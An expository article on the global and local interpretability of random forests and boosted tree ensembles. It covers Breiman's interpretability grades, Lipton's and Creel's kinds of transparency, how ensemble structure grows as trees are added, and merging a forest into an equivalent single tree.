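# Global and local interpretability of tree ensembles

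## What is a tree ensemble, and what does it mean to understand one?

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees into one prediction. The best-known kind is the random forest, whose trees are trained on separate random samples of the data and vote on the answer. The other common kind is the boosted ensemble, which adds trees one after another, each correcting the earlier trees' errors. Both are used mostly on tables of data, in which each row is a case (such as a loan applicant or a patient) and each column is a feature (such as income or blood pressure).

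Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand a model. Each step in a tree ensemble is a simple test, usually a comparison of two numbers, so anyone with enough patience can follow a single prediction. But a typical ensemble holds hundreds of trees and thousands of rules, far more than a person can survey. Researchers therefore distinguish local from global interpretability. Local interpretability concerns one prediction, such as why the model rejected a particular applicant. Global interpretability concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs, or at least all likely ones, such as which applicants it rejects and on what grounds.

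### How a decision tree works

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests. For example, a lender's tree might first test whether an applicant's income is at most 30, with all amounts in thousands. If it is, the tree refuses the loan. If not, the tree tests whether debt is at most 20, and approves the loan only if it is. Each test is a split, on one feature at one threshold. The first test is the root, and the endpoints are leaves, each holding a prediction. A path is the sequence of tests an applicant goes through from root to leaf. Someone with an income of 45 and a debt of 15 takes the path "income above 30, debt at most 20" and gets the loan.

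On a chart of income against debt, this tree divides the plane into three rectangles, each with one answer. Each rectangle can be described briefly by the splits that lead to it, and in *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) counts this among the main reasons people can understand small trees. Size matters because a tree without a size limit can fit any finite set of data perfectly, including the noise.

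To build a tree, the training algorithm searches the features and thresholds for the split that most reduces the error on the training data, then repeats the search within each resulting group until it meets a stopping rule. A slightly different sample can change an early split and everything below it. Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Prediction*, point out that this instability harms interpretation as well as accuracy, since conclusions about which features matter may depend on the sample.

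### From one tree to many

A random forest makes use of this instability. For each tree, the algorithm draws a new training set at random from the original one, with replacement, so some cases appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. This is bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating. The algorithm also considers only a small random subset of the features at each split. In one setting that Breiman (2001) tested in *Random Forests*, it considers five features per split when the data set has 24. Without this restriction, one or two strong features would sit at the top of nearly every tree, and the trees would make much the same mistakes.

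Different mistakes are what the method needs. If three trees are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 80% of the time and the extra trees add nothing. Breiman expressed this as an upper bound on the forest's error,

$$\text{error} \le \bar\rho\,\frac{1-s^2}{s^2},$$

where *s*, the strength, is the average margin by which votes for the right class exceed votes for its strongest rival, and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the trees' margins. Breiman thought the bound probably loose and valued it as a guide: halving the correlation at the same strength halves the bound.

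Boosting adds trees in sequence. Suppose a model of loan losses starts by predicting the average loss, 10, for every loan, and one loan lost 18. The first tree learns to predict each loan's actual loss minus its predicted loss, which is 8 for this loan. The model adds a fraction of that tree's output, say a tenth, and the next tree learns to predict the differences that remain. In symbols, $F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu h_m(x)$, where $h_m$ is the new tree and $\nu$ the fraction. Boosting relies on shallow trees that individually fit the training data too loosely, whereas forests usually rely on deep trees that individually fit it too closely, according to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, the guide to a widely used software library.

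### Votes, averages and sums

Two more trees turn the lender's tree into a small forest, the loan forest, in which the majority decides.

| Tree | Rule (in thousands) | Income 45, debt 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse if income is at most 30; otherwise approve if debt is at most 20 | Approve |
| B | Approve if debt is at most 10 or income is above 50 | Refuse |
| C | Approve if income is above 40 | Approve |

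The applicant gets the loan by two votes to one. A real forest has far more than three trees, and an algorithm learns them from data, but this example is enough to show most of how a large forest works.

In Breiman's definition, each tree casts one vote. Scikit-learn's forests average the trees' probabilities instead, which can give a different answer. Suppose trees A and C each give approval a probability of 0.55 and tree B gives it 0.05. Approval still wins the vote two to one, but its average probability is 0.38, so averaging leads to a refusal.

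In a boosted classifier, each tree contributes a number, and a formula converts the total into a probability, even when the final answer is yes or no. One tree with an extreme value can therefore outweigh several with mild values, which is impossible when every tree has exactly one vote. When the score is a sum or an average, a method can also explain it tree by tree and add up the results. This doesn't work for a majority vote, because individual trees can change their votes without changing the answer until the majority flips.

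### Breiman's grades

The question of whether anyone can understand a random forest is as old as the method. In *Statistical Modeling*, published the same year as *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) graded single trees and forests on interpretability and prediction. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because tracing "the tangled web that generated a plurality vote from 100 trees" was a Herculean task.

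The evidence for the prediction grades was a comparison of single trees and forests on ten data sets. On letter recognition, a single tree misclassified 12.4% of test cases and a forest 3.4%. Using a forest reduced the error from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. *Random Forests* reports larger gaps, for instance 33.3% against 24.4% on German credit data, but its "one tree" is an average member of the forest, unpruned and built from random subsets of features. On the diabetes data, such a tree erred 33.1% of the time, compared with 25.3% for the ordinary single tree. The first comparison is therefore more useful to a lender who wants to know how much accuracy they would lose by using a readable tree.

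A simple model can still be much less accurate than an ensemble. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko predicted household income from survey answers. A tree of four rules explained 28% of the variation in new data, while a boosted ensemble of 500 trees explained 55% but would take 32,000 rules to write out. But Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data with meaningful features.

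Breiman supported the A+ in interpretability with a story. In a study of delays in criminal trials, he had shown a large tree to an audience of Colorado judges. One of its splits was on District N, where cases took longer. On the way out, Breiman heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge had read the tree correctly but then gone beyond it, since the split shows that District N is slower, not why. Räz distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand the world, and a readable tree guarantees only the first.

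Breiman cared more about the second, and argued that the goal was accurate information, and interpretability was one way to get it. In one example, he used records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 features. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model that doctors knew how to read, had an error of 17.4%, and a forest had an error of 12.3%. Breiman then shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much the forest's error rose. Features 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest with either one alone had an error of only 14.3%. The regression coefficients had pointed to features 7 and 11, but a regression with just those two did worse than predicting survival for everyone. So a forest that nobody can read yielded a true and useful global fact, though a limited one, because a ranking of features doesn't show which patients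 the forest predicts will die.

Statisticians have since adopted forests, a change that *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) sums up, with reservations, as "Breiman won". Forests are still considered hard to interpret, however. Mairhöfer and colleagues, for example, start from the contrast between opaque forests and readable but unstable trees.

### What a person who understood a forest could do

The F is hard to assess until we specify which ability was graded. "Understanding" can mean at least four different abilities, and the loan forest example shows how they differ.

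A person can follow every step of a single prediction. For the applicant with income 45 and debt 15, the steps are five tests (two in tree A, two in tree B and one in tree C) and a count of the trees' votes.

An explanation of the decision can leave out tree B's two tests, because they made no difference to the outcome. An income above 40 and a debt of at most 20 secure the votes of A and C, and therefore the loan, however B votes. It also helps to know that with an income of 38 the same applicant would have lost C's vote and the loan. Neither fact is in the list of five tests, so both have to be worked out.

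A third ability is predicting the model's answers in one's head. Most people could use the three rules to do this for a new applicant, but nobody could do it with 500 trees, however simple each rule is. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the general point that simplicity is not enough when there are very many simple rules.

Finally there is the logic of the whole. The loan forest comes down to this policy:

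- income at most 30: refuse
- income above 30 and up to 40: approve if debt is at most 10
- income above 40 and up to 50: approve if debt is at most 20
- income above 50: approve

No single tree contains this policy. A person could compute many answers from the three trees without noticing that debt stops mattering above an income of 50.

### Lipton's and Creel's distinctions

The most widely used vocabulary for these differences comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). In the strictest sense, a model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton also defines simulatability as a person's ability to take the input and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton noted that the number of nodes in a tree can grow much faster than the length of a path, so a tree can meet the second definition without meeting the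 first. A full tree 20 levels deep has over a million leaves, but a prediction takes at most 20 tests. Lipton therefore suggested two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one based on the work per prediction.

The deep tree is too large to take in at once, but a person could work through one of its predictions in a reasonable time. The ensemble of Liu and colleagues, with 500 trees of depth six, is also too large to take in at once. One of its predictions takes up to 3,000 tests, or about four hours at five seconds each. Whether that is a reasonable time is a matter of judgment, and Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective. Lipton concluded that decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a deep one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) accordingly caps the depth of ordinary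 decision trees in its experiments to keep them simulatable.

Decomposability, Lipton's second notion, requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation, such as a tree node that reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". If the features mean something to the reader, a voting forest meets this requirement about as well as a single tree, because its nodes are of the same kind. A boosted ensemble meets it less well, because a leaf that adds 0.03 to a score corrects earlier trees and means little alone. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) counts decomposability as a form of global interpretability, "on a modular level". That seems too generous for forests, because someone who read only tree A would conclude that a debt above 20 always rules out a loan, but the forest lends to anyone with an income above 50.

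Lipton's third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Forests do rather well by this standard because their error converges to a limit as the number of trees grows, as Breiman proved.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that a system carries out, the high-level rules that lead from input to output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, including how its parts interact. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual data and hardware.

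For tree A alone, a printout of the tree supplies the first two kinds of transparency almost at once. With a large forest, it is possible to have one without the other. The forest's developer knows the training procedure and can open any tree, and a log of the leaves that an applicant reached covers much of the run. But the developer lacks functional transparency of the learned rule, the counterpart of the four-line policy above. Someone who knows the policy by heart, on the other hand, may know nothing about a particular run. If a clerk types an income of 45,000 into a loan forest that takes income in thousands, the forest approves the loan regardless of the applicant's debt, and only a record of the input reveals the mistake. Creel maintains that each of the three kinds can exist without the others. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) instead presents Lipton's levels as nested,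 so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

Creel objects that working through one prediction, as Lipton's step-by-step test requires, cannot make a whole model transparent. Some paths are short and easy, so a model could count as transparent through "the luck of the simplest path". Creel allows that Lipton may have meant every possible path, but thinks even this is not enough, because a person also needs to know how the parts relate. The objection is sound against a test based on how much work each prediction takes. It is weaker against Lipton's stricter demand that a person take in the entire model at once, which Creel treats as a different kind of transparency.

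Whether single predictions are enough to understand a whole model depends on the type of model. In a linear model, Räz observes, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so the model's behaviour at one point reveals its behaviour at all points. Trees and forests lack this property. The applicant with an income of 45 could try different debts and discover that the loan forest's debt limit is 20, but could not infer from this that the limit is 10 at an income of 35 or that there is no limit at 60.

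## How does the structure of an ensemble grow as trees are added?

The loan forest has a different debt limit in each income band. None of its three trees contains that pattern, which comes from the way their thresholds overlap. Adding trees creates more overlaps, but how fast the structure grows depends a lot on what we count.

### Leaves, combinations and cells

The stored size of a forest grows in proportion to the number of trees. A tree of depth three has at most eight leaves and seven splits, so 100 such trees have at most 800 leaves and 700 splits. The work per prediction grows at the same rate because an input follows one path through every tree, which takes at most 300 tests for these 100 trees. *Hyperparameters and Tuning Strategies for Random Forest* (2018) also reports that computation time grows linearly with the number of trees.

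The number of possible leaf combinations grows much faster than the number of leaves. Every input ends up in one leaf of each tree, so an ensemble of T trees with L leaves per tree has $L^T$ possible combinations. With eight leaves per tree, ten trees have about 1.07 billion combinations, and 100 trees have about 2 × 10^90. Each additional tree adds eight leaves but multiplies the number of combinations by eight.

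Many of these combinations can never occur. In the loan forest, trees A and B have three leaves each and tree C has two, which makes 18 combinations. But no applicant can reach both A's leaf for incomes up to 30 and C's leaf for incomes above 40. Only ten of the 18 are possible.

Another way to count is to forget the trees and look only at their thresholds. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, a study of how to merge a forest into the smallest equivalent tree, extend every threshold across the whole input space. This cuts the space into boxes, or cells. No threshold runs through a cell, so all the inputs in it take the same paths and get the same answer. If feature *j* has $H_j$ distinct thresholds, they divide its range into $H_j + 1$ intervals, and with *p* features the number of cells is

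$$\prod_{j=1}^{p}(H_j+1).$$

The loan forest has thresholds at incomes of 30, 40 and 50 and at debts of 10 and 20, so it has 4 × 3 = 12 cells.

The table compares these counts for eight-leaf trees trained on 1,000 rows with five features. The cell counts are the highest possible, reached only when the splits are spread evenly over the features.

| Trees | Stored leaves | Tests per prediction | Leaf combinations | Cells, at most |
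|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 30 | 10^9 | 760,000 |
| 100 | 800 | 300 | 2 × 10^90 | 6 × 10^10 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 | 10^903 | 10^15 |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 30,000 | 10^9031 | 10^15 |

### Limits on a merged tree

A merged tree is a single decision tree that gives the same answer as the ensemble on every input. One way to build it is to hang a copy of the second tree from every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third from every leaf of the result, and so on. At each leaf of this stacked tree, all the votes are known, so the leaf can hold the majority's answer. If the ensemble has $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each, the stacked tree has $L^T$ leaves, one for each combination of leaves from the original trees.

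A merged tree can also be built from the thresholds alone. For the loan forest, this tree first sorts applicants into the four income bands and then sorts each band by debt, giving one leaf per cell. Both constructions always work, so the number of leaves in the smallest merged tree is at most the smaller of the two counts. That limit is 12 for the loan forest, but six leaves are enough: one for the lowest income band, one for the highest, and two for each band in between.

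Stacking also limits the depth to the sum of the trees' depths, because the longest path in the stacked tree consists of at most one full path from each tree. Vidal and colleagues use this argument to prove that the shallowest merged tree is no deeper than that sum. For the loan forest, the sum is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and the shallowest merged tree has a depth of 3. So even if a merged tree has many leaves, a single prediction need not take more tests than the forest could require.

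Some forests do reach the depth limit. In Vidal and colleagues' example, each of *d* one-split trees votes to refuse if its own feature is at most zero, and another *d* − 1 trees always vote to approve. A refusal requires the votes of all *d* one-split trees, so a merged tree has to check *d* features before it can refuse. But it can approve as soon as one feature is above zero, so it has only *d* + 1 leaves. With *d* = 21, it has 22 leaves, although the forest has 2,097,152 leaf combinations.

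### Why the growth levels off

In the table, the cell count stops at 10^15 because the training data allow only a limited number of useful splits. In *n* training rows, a feature takes at most *n* different values, with at most *n* − 1 gaps between them. Two thresholds in the same gap divide the training rows the same way. For example, if no applicant in the data earned between 40 and 43, splits at 41 and 42 put the same applicants on each side. If we count thresholds in the same gap as one, each feature has at most *n* − 1 useful thresholds, and *p* features allow at most $n^p$ cells.

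A real forest can have more distinct thresholds than that. *On the asymptotics of random forests* (Scornet, 2014) describes Breiman's forests as splitting only midway between two consecutive data points. But each tree has its own random sample, and when a row is missing from the sample, the midpoints next to it change. Every midpoint still belongs to a pair of training values, and *n* values form only *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For 1,000 rows, that is 499,500 possible thresholds per feature, so the number of distinct thresholds must eventually stop growing.

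New trees keep adding thresholds, and therefore cells, if the algorithm draws its thresholds at random from a continuous range, as in the "uniform forests" that Scornet also studied. However, the later thresholds all fall between neighboring training values that already have a threshold between them.

Coarser data lower the limit on the number of cells. Vidal and colleagues sorted each continuous feature into ten bins, which leaves nine possible thresholds per feature. With eight such features, a forest can have at most 100 million cells, however many trees it has.

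Once new trees stop adding thresholds, the number of cells depends mainly on the number of features, which is the exponent in $n^p$. Each additional feature can multiply the number of cells by its number of bins, *n*, which is two for a yes-or-no feature. Vidal and colleagues saw this in the running time of their merging algorithm on credit data from the scoring company FICO, which grew exponentially as they went from 2 to 17 features, but much less as they went from 3 to 20 trees. Running time is only an indirect measure of the number of cells, but it is sensitive to the same quantities because the algorithm searches through blocks of cells.

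The time also fell as they added training rows, which surprised them. They attribute this to the trees having more similar split points when trained on more data, which leaves fewer distinct thresholds. The actual count can therefore fall as the amount of data grows, even though the theoretical limit rises. I don't expect this to hold for every forest, since these trees were only three levels deep.

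Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) point out in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that trees grown to full depth can have as many leaves as there are training rows. More data can therefore give these trees more splits.

### A vote that is small as a forest and huge as a tree

Suppose a lender asks 21 yes-or-no questions and approves anyone with at least 11 yeses. A forest can represent this rule with 21 trees, each of which splits once on a different question and votes according to the answer. The forest has 42 leaves in total.

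A single tree that makes the same decisions needs at least 352,716 leaves for approvals alone, one for each set of answers with exactly 11 yeses. If two applicants with different sets of 11 yeses reached the same leaf, there would be some question that the first answered yes and the second answered no. The path to the leaf couldn't include that question, or it would have separated them. So if the first applicant's answer to that question changed to no, the applicant would still reach the same leaf, and the tree would wrongly approve someone with only ten yeses.

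Every set of exactly 11 yeses therefore needs its own leaf, and there are

$$\binom{21}{11} = 352{,}716$$

such sets. The same argument for applicants with exactly 11 noes gives another 352,716 leaves for refusals. A tree that asks the questions in order and stops at the eleventh yes or the eleventh no has exactly this many leaves, 705,432 in total, so no tree can do better.

Most of those leaves come from repetition. After four questions, an applicant who answered yes, yes, no, no is in the same position as one who answered no, no, yes, yes, but the tree has a separate branch for each. A decision diagram is a decision tree that stores identical subtrees once and shares them. Here it needs one decision node for each combination of yeses and noes so far, each from 0 to 10, which makes 11 × 11 = 121 nodes. With 101 questions, a tree would need about 2 × 10^29 leaves for approvals, while a diagram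 would need 2,601 decision nodes.

The size of a forest's logic therefore depends on how it is written. The same rule takes 705,432 leaves as a tree, 121 nodes as a diagram, 21 splits as a forest and one sentence in English. A huge merged tree does not prove that the forest's behaviour is complicated, because a single tree can need a huge number of leaves to express a simple counting rule.

Sharing does not always help. For example, 21 one-split boosted trees could add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to a score, with each tree adding its amount when the answer to its question is yes. Every combination of answers gives a different total, so a tree or diagram that reproduces the score needs 2,097,152 endpoints, even though the formula for the score fits on one line.

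Intermediate forms exist too. Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu (2024), in *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees*, asked how large the trees must become if a forest has to represent the majority of *n* yes-or-no features with fewer than *n* trees. They cite an earlier result that T trees need on the order of at least

$$\left(\frac{2^n}{\sqrt n}\right)^{2/(T+1)}$$

nodes. For one tree the exponent is 1, so the size is exponential in *n*. For three trees the exponent is 1/2, so the minimum falls to roughly the square root. Akutsu and colleagues then proved that removing a small, fixed number of trees from the original *n* is affordable: with 2*c* trees fewer, the largest tree needs at most on the order of $n^{c+1}$ nodes. Their exact construction does not carry over to forests of larger trees, because joining *n* trees of size *s* may take a tree of size on the order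 of $s^n$. For those forests they had to allow a small share of wrong answers.

In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) avoid the explosion by building a logic circuit that sorts the trees' votes. Each step takes two votes and outputs their "or" and their "and", which moves any yes ahead of any no. With 21 votes, the eleventh sorted vote is yes exactly when at least 11 trees voted yes. The circuit's size is on the order of $S + Tk\log^2 T$, where *S* is the total size of the trees' formulas and *k* is the number of classes, so it grows only slightly faster than the forest.

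In Ji and Darwiche's experiments, a forest of 630 nodes became a circuit of 1,792 nodes but a decision diagram of over a million. Another forest, of 2,904 nodes, became a circuit of 4,100 nodes and a decision diagram of 15 nodes. The circuit is compact partly because it does not support finding the reasons for decisions efficiently. To do that, Ji and Darwiche first had to convert it into a more computationally demanding form that resembles a decision diagram.

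### The predictions settle while the forest keeps growing

Given the training data, a random forest's trees are independent draws, so for any applicant there is a fixed probability *q* that the next tree will vote to approve. As the number of trees $T$ grows, the share of approving votes gets closer to *q*, and the forest's decision settles on approval if *q* is above one half and on refusal if it is below. Breiman's proof that the error converges uses this idea. Scornet extended the convergence result from single inputs to the whole prediction function of forests that average their trees. This function approaches that of a forest with infinitely many trees, and the typical gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

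If the forest votes and has a finite number of possible thresholds, its predictions eventually stop changing. The number of cells is then also finite, and in each cell the vote share eventually stays on one side of one half, unless *q* is exactly one half. The merged tree can then stay the same too, even though each new tree makes the stored forest larger.

Borderline cases can take many trees to settle. If *q* is 0.6, a forest wrongly refuses the applicant about 25% of the time with 11 trees, about 2% of the time with 101, and practically never with 1,001. If *q* is 0.51, a forest of 1,001 trees still wrongly refuses the applicant about 26% of the time, and reducing that to 2% takes about 10,000 trees. Such an applicant's result depends largely on the random numbers used in training.

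The number of trees a forest needs therefore depends on how many borderline cases there are. Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026), in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?*, describe a formula by Hernández-Lobato and colleagues for the number of trees at which a forest agrees with the infinite forest on a share α of inputs:

$$T \approx \left(\frac{f(1/2)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(1-\alpha)}\right)^2,$$

where $f(1/2)$ is the density of inputs with *q* near one half. If the values of *q* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this density is 1, and 99% agreement takes about 1,600 trees. If borderline cases are a fifth as common, it takes about 64. On real data sets the estimates ranged from tens to thousands.

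Accuracy usually levels off sooner. Probst and Boulesteix (2017), in *To tune or not to tune the number of trees*, show that if a single tree misclassifies a case with probability ε, the expected squared error of the forest's vote share is

$$\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{T}.$$

For ε = 0.3, this is 0.30 with one tree, 0.111 with ten and 0.092 with 100, and it never falls below 0.09. Probst and Boulesteix also trained forests of 2,000 trees on 306 data sets, 1,000 times each. Most of the improvement came within the first 250 trees. They tested each training row using only the trees trained without it, a little over a third of the total, so about 90 trees would give the same accuracy on new data. All the data sets had fewer than 1,000 rows and 1,000 features, and results may differ on larger ones.

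Adding trees sometimes raises the error rate slightly. In 15 of the 149 data sets with two classes, the error at 2,000 trees was at least half a percentage point above its earlier low. This happens when single trees get some cases wrong slightly more than half the time. A small forest gets some of these cases right by chance, but as trees are added, its predictions for them converge to the wrong answer.

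Feature rankings need many more trees to stabilize than predictions do. If two features are nearly identical, a tree's choice between them barely affects the prediction, but it does affect which one gets credit. Porvatov and colleagues report that a study of genetic data, with up to 139,101 features, recommended as many as 708,000 trees for a stable selection of features or individuals. A forest can therefore be large enough to predict well while a global summary of it still changes between training runs.

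People often use far more trees than accuracy seems to require. *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?* (2024) reviewed studies that use causal forests, which estimate treatment effects. The studies that reported a number of trees used between 300 and 100,000, with a median of 4,000. The review recommends erring on the side of more trees, since the only drawbacks are time and memory. That advice is sound for prediction, but it doesn't account for how much harder a larger forest is to read.

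A forest becomes simpler by one statistical measure as trees are added. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, treat each prediction as a weighted average of outcomes in the training data. A fully grown tree predicts the outcome of a single training row. If two such trees use different rows for a new applicant, their average gives each row a weight of one half. The measure, called the "effective number of parameters", is the number of training rows times the sum of the squared weights, so with 500 rows it falls from 500 for one tree to 250 for two. In simulations, it kept falling for new inputs as the forest grew, and the prediction error either fell or stayed level.

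Averaging trees can make a function smoother but longer to write down. Averaging a tree that jumps at an income of 40 with one that jumps at 50 replaces one large step with two smaller ones, so the result needs an extra threshold. Curth and colleagues note that larger forests can represent a richer set of functions than single trees.

Boosted ensembles do not tend to settle in the same way, because each new tree depends on the errors of the trees before it. In the same simulations, their effective number of parameters rose as trees were added. Too many trees can also make a boosted ensemble fit the noise in its training data, which gives developers a reason to limit the number of trees that does not apply to random forests.

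## How large is a forest once it is merged into a single tree or diagram?

The limits on the size of a merged tree are too wide to be much use for any particular forest, so the only way to find a forest's merged size is to merge it and measure the result. The loan forest is small enough to merge by hand.

### Merging the loan forest

The three trees have eight leaves in total. Suppose we stack them in the order A, B, C and drop any test that can no longer matter.

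If income is at most 30, trees A and C both vote to refuse, since C approves only above 40. B's vote makes no difference, so this branch shrinks to a single leaf. If income is above 30 and debt is at most 10, A and B both approve and C's vote makes no difference. If income is above 30 and debt is above 20, A refuses, so B and C must both approve, which happens only when income is above 50. For the remaining applicants, whose debts are between 10 and 20, A approves, so they get the loan if either B (income above 50) or C (income above 40) also approves.

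This tree has seven leaves and a depth of five. The applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 15 still goes through five tests, as many as in the forest. A better tree starts with the income threshold of 40:

- income at most 40: refuse if income is at most 30; otherwise approve if debt is at most 10
- income above 40: approve if income is above 50; otherwise approve if debt is at most 20

The merged tree has six leaves and a depth of three, and no tree that makes the same decisions has fewer leaves or is shallower. The applicant now meets three tests: income above 40, income at most 50, and debt at most 20.

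But there is another tree of exactly the same size, which starts with debt:

- debt at most 10: approve if income is above 30
- debt above 10 and up to 20: approve if income is above 40
- debt above 20: approve if income is above 50

The decisions are identical, but this version makes it obvious that applicants with more debt need more income. So even after an exact merge, someone still has to choose which version to show the reader.

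### Searching for the smallest tree

Vidal and colleagues automated the search for the smallest single tree that makes exactly the same predictions as the ensemble. Their method can minimize the tree's depth, its number of leaves, or its depth first and then its number of leaves. They call the result a "born-again tree", a name they took from 1996 work by Breiman and Shang, who used an ensemble to generate new data and trained a single tree on it. That tree came close to the ensemble's accuracy.

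Their algorithm works on regions, which are rectangular blocks of neighboring cells. The loan forest's 12 cells form 60 regions. If every cell in a region has the same answer, the region needs no tests. Otherwise the algorithm tries each threshold that cuts the region in two, and the depth it needs is

$$\Phi(R)=\min_{\text{cuts}}\bigl\{1+\max\bigl(\Phi(R_1),\Phi(R_2)\bigr)\bigr\},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two parts. In words, a cut costs one test plus whatever the harder part still needs, and the algorithm keeps the cheapest cut. It stores each region's result, because the same region comes up many times.

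For the loan forest, if the first cut is at an income of 30, the lower part needs no more tests because everyone there is refused, but the upper part needs three more, so the longest path has four tests. If the first cut is at 40, each part needs two more tests, so the longest path has three.

At this point the algorithm can skip the other income thresholds, because a larger region never needs a shallower tree than a smaller one inside it. Both parts already need two tests. Moving the cut up from 40 enlarges the lower part, and moving it down enlarges the upper part, so neither move can bring the total depth below three. This shortcut means the algorithm has to try only a few of the thresholds for each feature. It works only for depth, so minimizing the number of leaves takes much longer.

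### Why no fast method is known for every forest

Vidal and colleagues proved that finding the smallest merged tree is NP-hard, so a fast method for every forest would also give a fast method for a large family of problems that have no known fast method. Their proof uses one of these problems, 3-SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition mentions three variables, as in "x is true, or y is true, or z is false".

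Any such list can be turned into a forest. For *k* conditions, the forest has *k* trees of depth three, each of which votes yes exactly when its own condition holds, and *k* − 1 trees that always vote no. A majority of these 2*k* − 1 trees is *k* votes, so the forest answers yes only if all the conditions hold. If no assignment meets them all, the forest always answers no, and the smallest merged tree is a single leaf marked "no". Anyone who could always find the smallest tree quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, by checking whether the result is that leaf.

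Checking a merged tree is NP-hard for the same reason. Suppose the proposed merged tree for such a forest is the single leaf "no". To confirm that it is faithful, a checker has to establish that no assignment meets all the conditions. Agreement on a million inputs doesn't prove that a merged tree is faithful, although one counterexample is enough to show that it isn't.

The trees in this proof have at most eight leaves each, so the problem is hard even when every tree is small. The hard cases do, however, need many features. With two features, as in the loan forest, a program can check every cell.

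### What happened to ten shallow trees

Vidal and colleagues tested the method on six data sets, chosen because forests of ten trees did clearly better on them than single trees. They split each data set into training and test data in ten ways, and for each split they trained a forest of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. The averages were as follows.

| Data set | Leaves in forest | Depth of shallowest merged tree | Its leaves | Fewest leaves in any merged tree |
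|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-Cancer | 61 | 12.5 | 2,279 | 890 |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 47 | 8.9 | 120 | 37 |
| FICO (credit) | 47 | 8.6 | 71 | 39 |
| HTRU2 (astronomy) | 43 | 6.0 | 20 | 12 |
| Pima-Diabetes | 54 | 9.6 | 460 | 170 |
| Seeds | 56 | 10.2 | 451 | 215 |
| Average | 51 | 9.3 | 567 | 227 |

The usual summary of these results, that 51 leaves became 567, overstates the growth. The algorithm chose the trees with 567 leaves only for their depth, so they could have unnecessary leaves wherever these did not lengthen the longest path. When Vidal and colleagues minimized the number of leaves among the shallowest trees, the average fell to 266. When they minimized leaves regardless of depth, it fell to 227.

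On three of the six data sets, the merged tree with the fewest leaves was smaller than the forest, contrary to the usual assumption that the equivalent tree is much larger. That assumption held on Breast-Cancer, where even the smallest merged tree had about 15 times as many leaves as the forest.

Merging reduced the number of tests per prediction on every data set. A forest of ten trees with depth three can take 30 tests per prediction, whereas the longest path in the shallowest merged tree averaged 9.3 tests. On Breast-Cancer, merging therefore made each decision easier to follow but the model harder to read as a whole.

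The size of the merged tree also varied a lot between forests trained on largely the same data. The ten Breast-Cancer forests had between 57 and 68 leaves, but their shallowest merged trees had between 541 and 4,091. On the FICO data, forests with at least 40 leaves became trees with between five and 269 leaves. The number of leaves in a forest is therefore a very poor measure of how complicated its behavior is.

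Finding the shallowest tree took 6.7 seconds on average, and finding the one with the fewest leaves took 234 seconds. Vidal and colleagues also built a faster version that picks each cut from a random sample of cells, then uses a solver to prove that each finished region has only one answer. It took 0.28 seconds, and its trees were still exactly faithful to the forest but about a fifth larger than necessary. It finished within a minute on a data set with over 130,000 rows and 50 features.

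### Most of the leaves were empty

A merged tree has to match the forest even on combinations of feature values that never appear in the training data. Some of these are impossible, such as a pregnant man in a medical data set, while others are possible but were not observed. The forest still makes a prediction for them, using thresholds its trees learned from other cases.

Vidal and colleagues removed these parts of the tree. Working from the bottom up, they replaced each split that had no training cases on one side with the side that had some. On average, 33 of 567 leaves remained. On Breast-Cancer, 36 of 2,279 remained, so more than 98% of that tree's leaves had described the forest's behavior in regions with no training data.

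Accuracy on new data hardly changed, averaging 80.3% compared with 80.4% for the forests. On COMPAS, FICO and HTRU2, the two accuracies were equal to three decimal places. Pruning shrank the trees with the fewest leaves further, to an average of 16 leaves, and their accuracy was again 80.3%.

Global interpretability can concern all inputs or only the likely ones. In these results, a description of how the forests treat cases like those in the training data fits on a page, while a description covering all possible inputs is often many times longer, and most of it concerns cases that may never arise. Much of the opacity of these small forests therefore comes from empty parts of the input space, where the trees' thresholds cross but no data supports the resulting pattern.

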